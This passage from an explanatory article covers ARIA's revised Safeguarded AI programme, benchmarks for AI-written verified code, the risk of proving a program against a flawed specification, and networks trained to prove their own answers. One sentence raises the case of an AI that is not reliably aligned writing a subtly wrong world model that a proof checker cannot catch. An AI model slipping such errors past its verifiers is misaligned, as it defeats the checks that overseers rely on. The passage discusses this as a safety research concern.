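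In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to tools and judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by letting many AI agents produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The tools are meant to cover the whole process from a model to an accepted proof. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, ranging from certificates for temporal logic to Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory. They should lead to a common language for systems that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks, including cases where the uncertainty can only be described by a credal set (a set of probability distributions). A specification in this language could limit the probability of harm compared with what would have happened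 if the system had done nothing.

Other teams are designing a database that stores world models, specifications and proofs together. It could reject any change that lacks a valid proof, and it would keep counterexamples so that AI agents could learn from failed attempts. For neural controllers, it would store learned certificates like those described earlier.

Ammann acknowledges that faster proof search makes the specification and the assumptions more important, because most of the remaining trust depends on them. She also leaves open how much AI can help if it is not reliably aligned. A proof checker can catch an invalid proof, but not a subtly wrong world model written by the same AI. The plan therefore funds ways to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It also funds research on how an outside party could confirm that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which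 is the question Dickson raised about the DNA machine.

ARIA stopped before building the general gatekeeper it had intended, so the change of plan is not evidence that gatekeepers fail. It does suggest that the agency now sees verified software as the quicker route to results, which is also where the technical case is strongest.

### Verified code written by AI

Proofs for AI-written code would be useful because programmers can no longer read all of it. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Language models now also write verification tools, such as vibecheck. If the AI supplies a machine-checkable proof with its code, a reviewer can concentrate on the specification.

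In September 2025, a team that included Tegmark published *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, with 12,504 formal specifications. Language models had to write programs together with proofs that a machine would accept. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. The difference is probably partly because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually leaves more of them to whoever writes the proof. On a separate set of Dafny tasks where the program already existed, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

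These results are a year old, and current language models can probably do better. Most of the tasks were also short, self-contained programs. A high score on them does not show that an AI could verify an operating system, where each proof depends on thousands of others and a small change can break many of them.

### Proving the wrong specification

Suppose a bank asks an AI for a program that transfers an amount x from account A to account B. The specification has two requirements:

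- The two balances have the same total before and after the transfer.
- The balance of B rises by x.

The AI writes a program that subtracts x from A and adds x to B, and proves that it meets both requirements for every x. A customer then enters −50. The program adds 50 to the customer's account, A, and takes 50 from B. The total is unchanged and B has increased by x, which is −50, so the program meets the specification. The bank forgot to specify that x must be positive and no larger than the balance of A.

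Testing might have caught this, because a tester would probably have tried a negative number. The proof could make the error harder to notice if it led the bank to test less. In March 2026 Shuvendu Lahiri published *Intent Formalization: A Grand Challenge for Reliable Coding in the Age of AI Agents*. Intent formalisation means turning what a person wants into a statement that a computer can check. No algorithm can confirm that the statement is right, because the intention exists only in the person's head or in informal notes.

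Software can still help people find mistakes in a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose several specifications and generate cases on which they disagree. For the bank, one candidate might allow any x and another only positive values. A solver would return an input such as −50, and an employee could decide at once whether to allow it. People can also write deliberately faulty programs and check whether the specification rejects them. Neither method finds an omission that all the candidates share.

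AI systems also make errors when they write specifications. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark in Lean, the best language model wrote specifications that accepted correct programs and rejected incorrect ones for only about half the tasks. Newer models may do better, but VERINA could measure this only because it had correct specifications to compare against, which a company with a new program usually lacks.

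### Networks trained to prove their answers

Most networks give no evidence that their answers are right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train a network to prove to a fixed checking algorithm that each answer is right, either by sending a single proof or by responding to a series of queries from the algorithm.

One of their test problems is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 91 and 35, the network should answer 7 and add the numbers 2 and −5 as proof. The checker then does two things:

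1. It confirms that 7 divides both 91 and 35.
2. It confirms that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 7 and cannot be larger than 7.

A false answer has no valid proof. If the network claimed 14, the first step would fail because 14 does not divide 91. If it claimed 1, it would need whole numbers u and v with 91u + 35v = 1, which is impossible because 91u + 35v is always a multiple of 7.

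The guarantee is therefore stronger for rejecting false answers than for proving true ones. The checker rejects false answers on every input, however the network behaves, apart from a small, controllable probability of error if it uses random questions. The network's ability to prove true answers is guaranteed only on average over the inputs it trains for. An attacker who chooses unusual inputs can make the network fail to produce a proof, but cannot make the checker accept a wrong answer.

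A small transformer trained on this problem with examples of accepted proofs could prove about 60 per cent of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. When the examples also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, it could prove more than 95 per cent. Every answer without a proof needs a fallback. If an AI system proved 95 per cent of its hourly plans for a power grid, the operator would still have to use the backup plan a little more than once a day.
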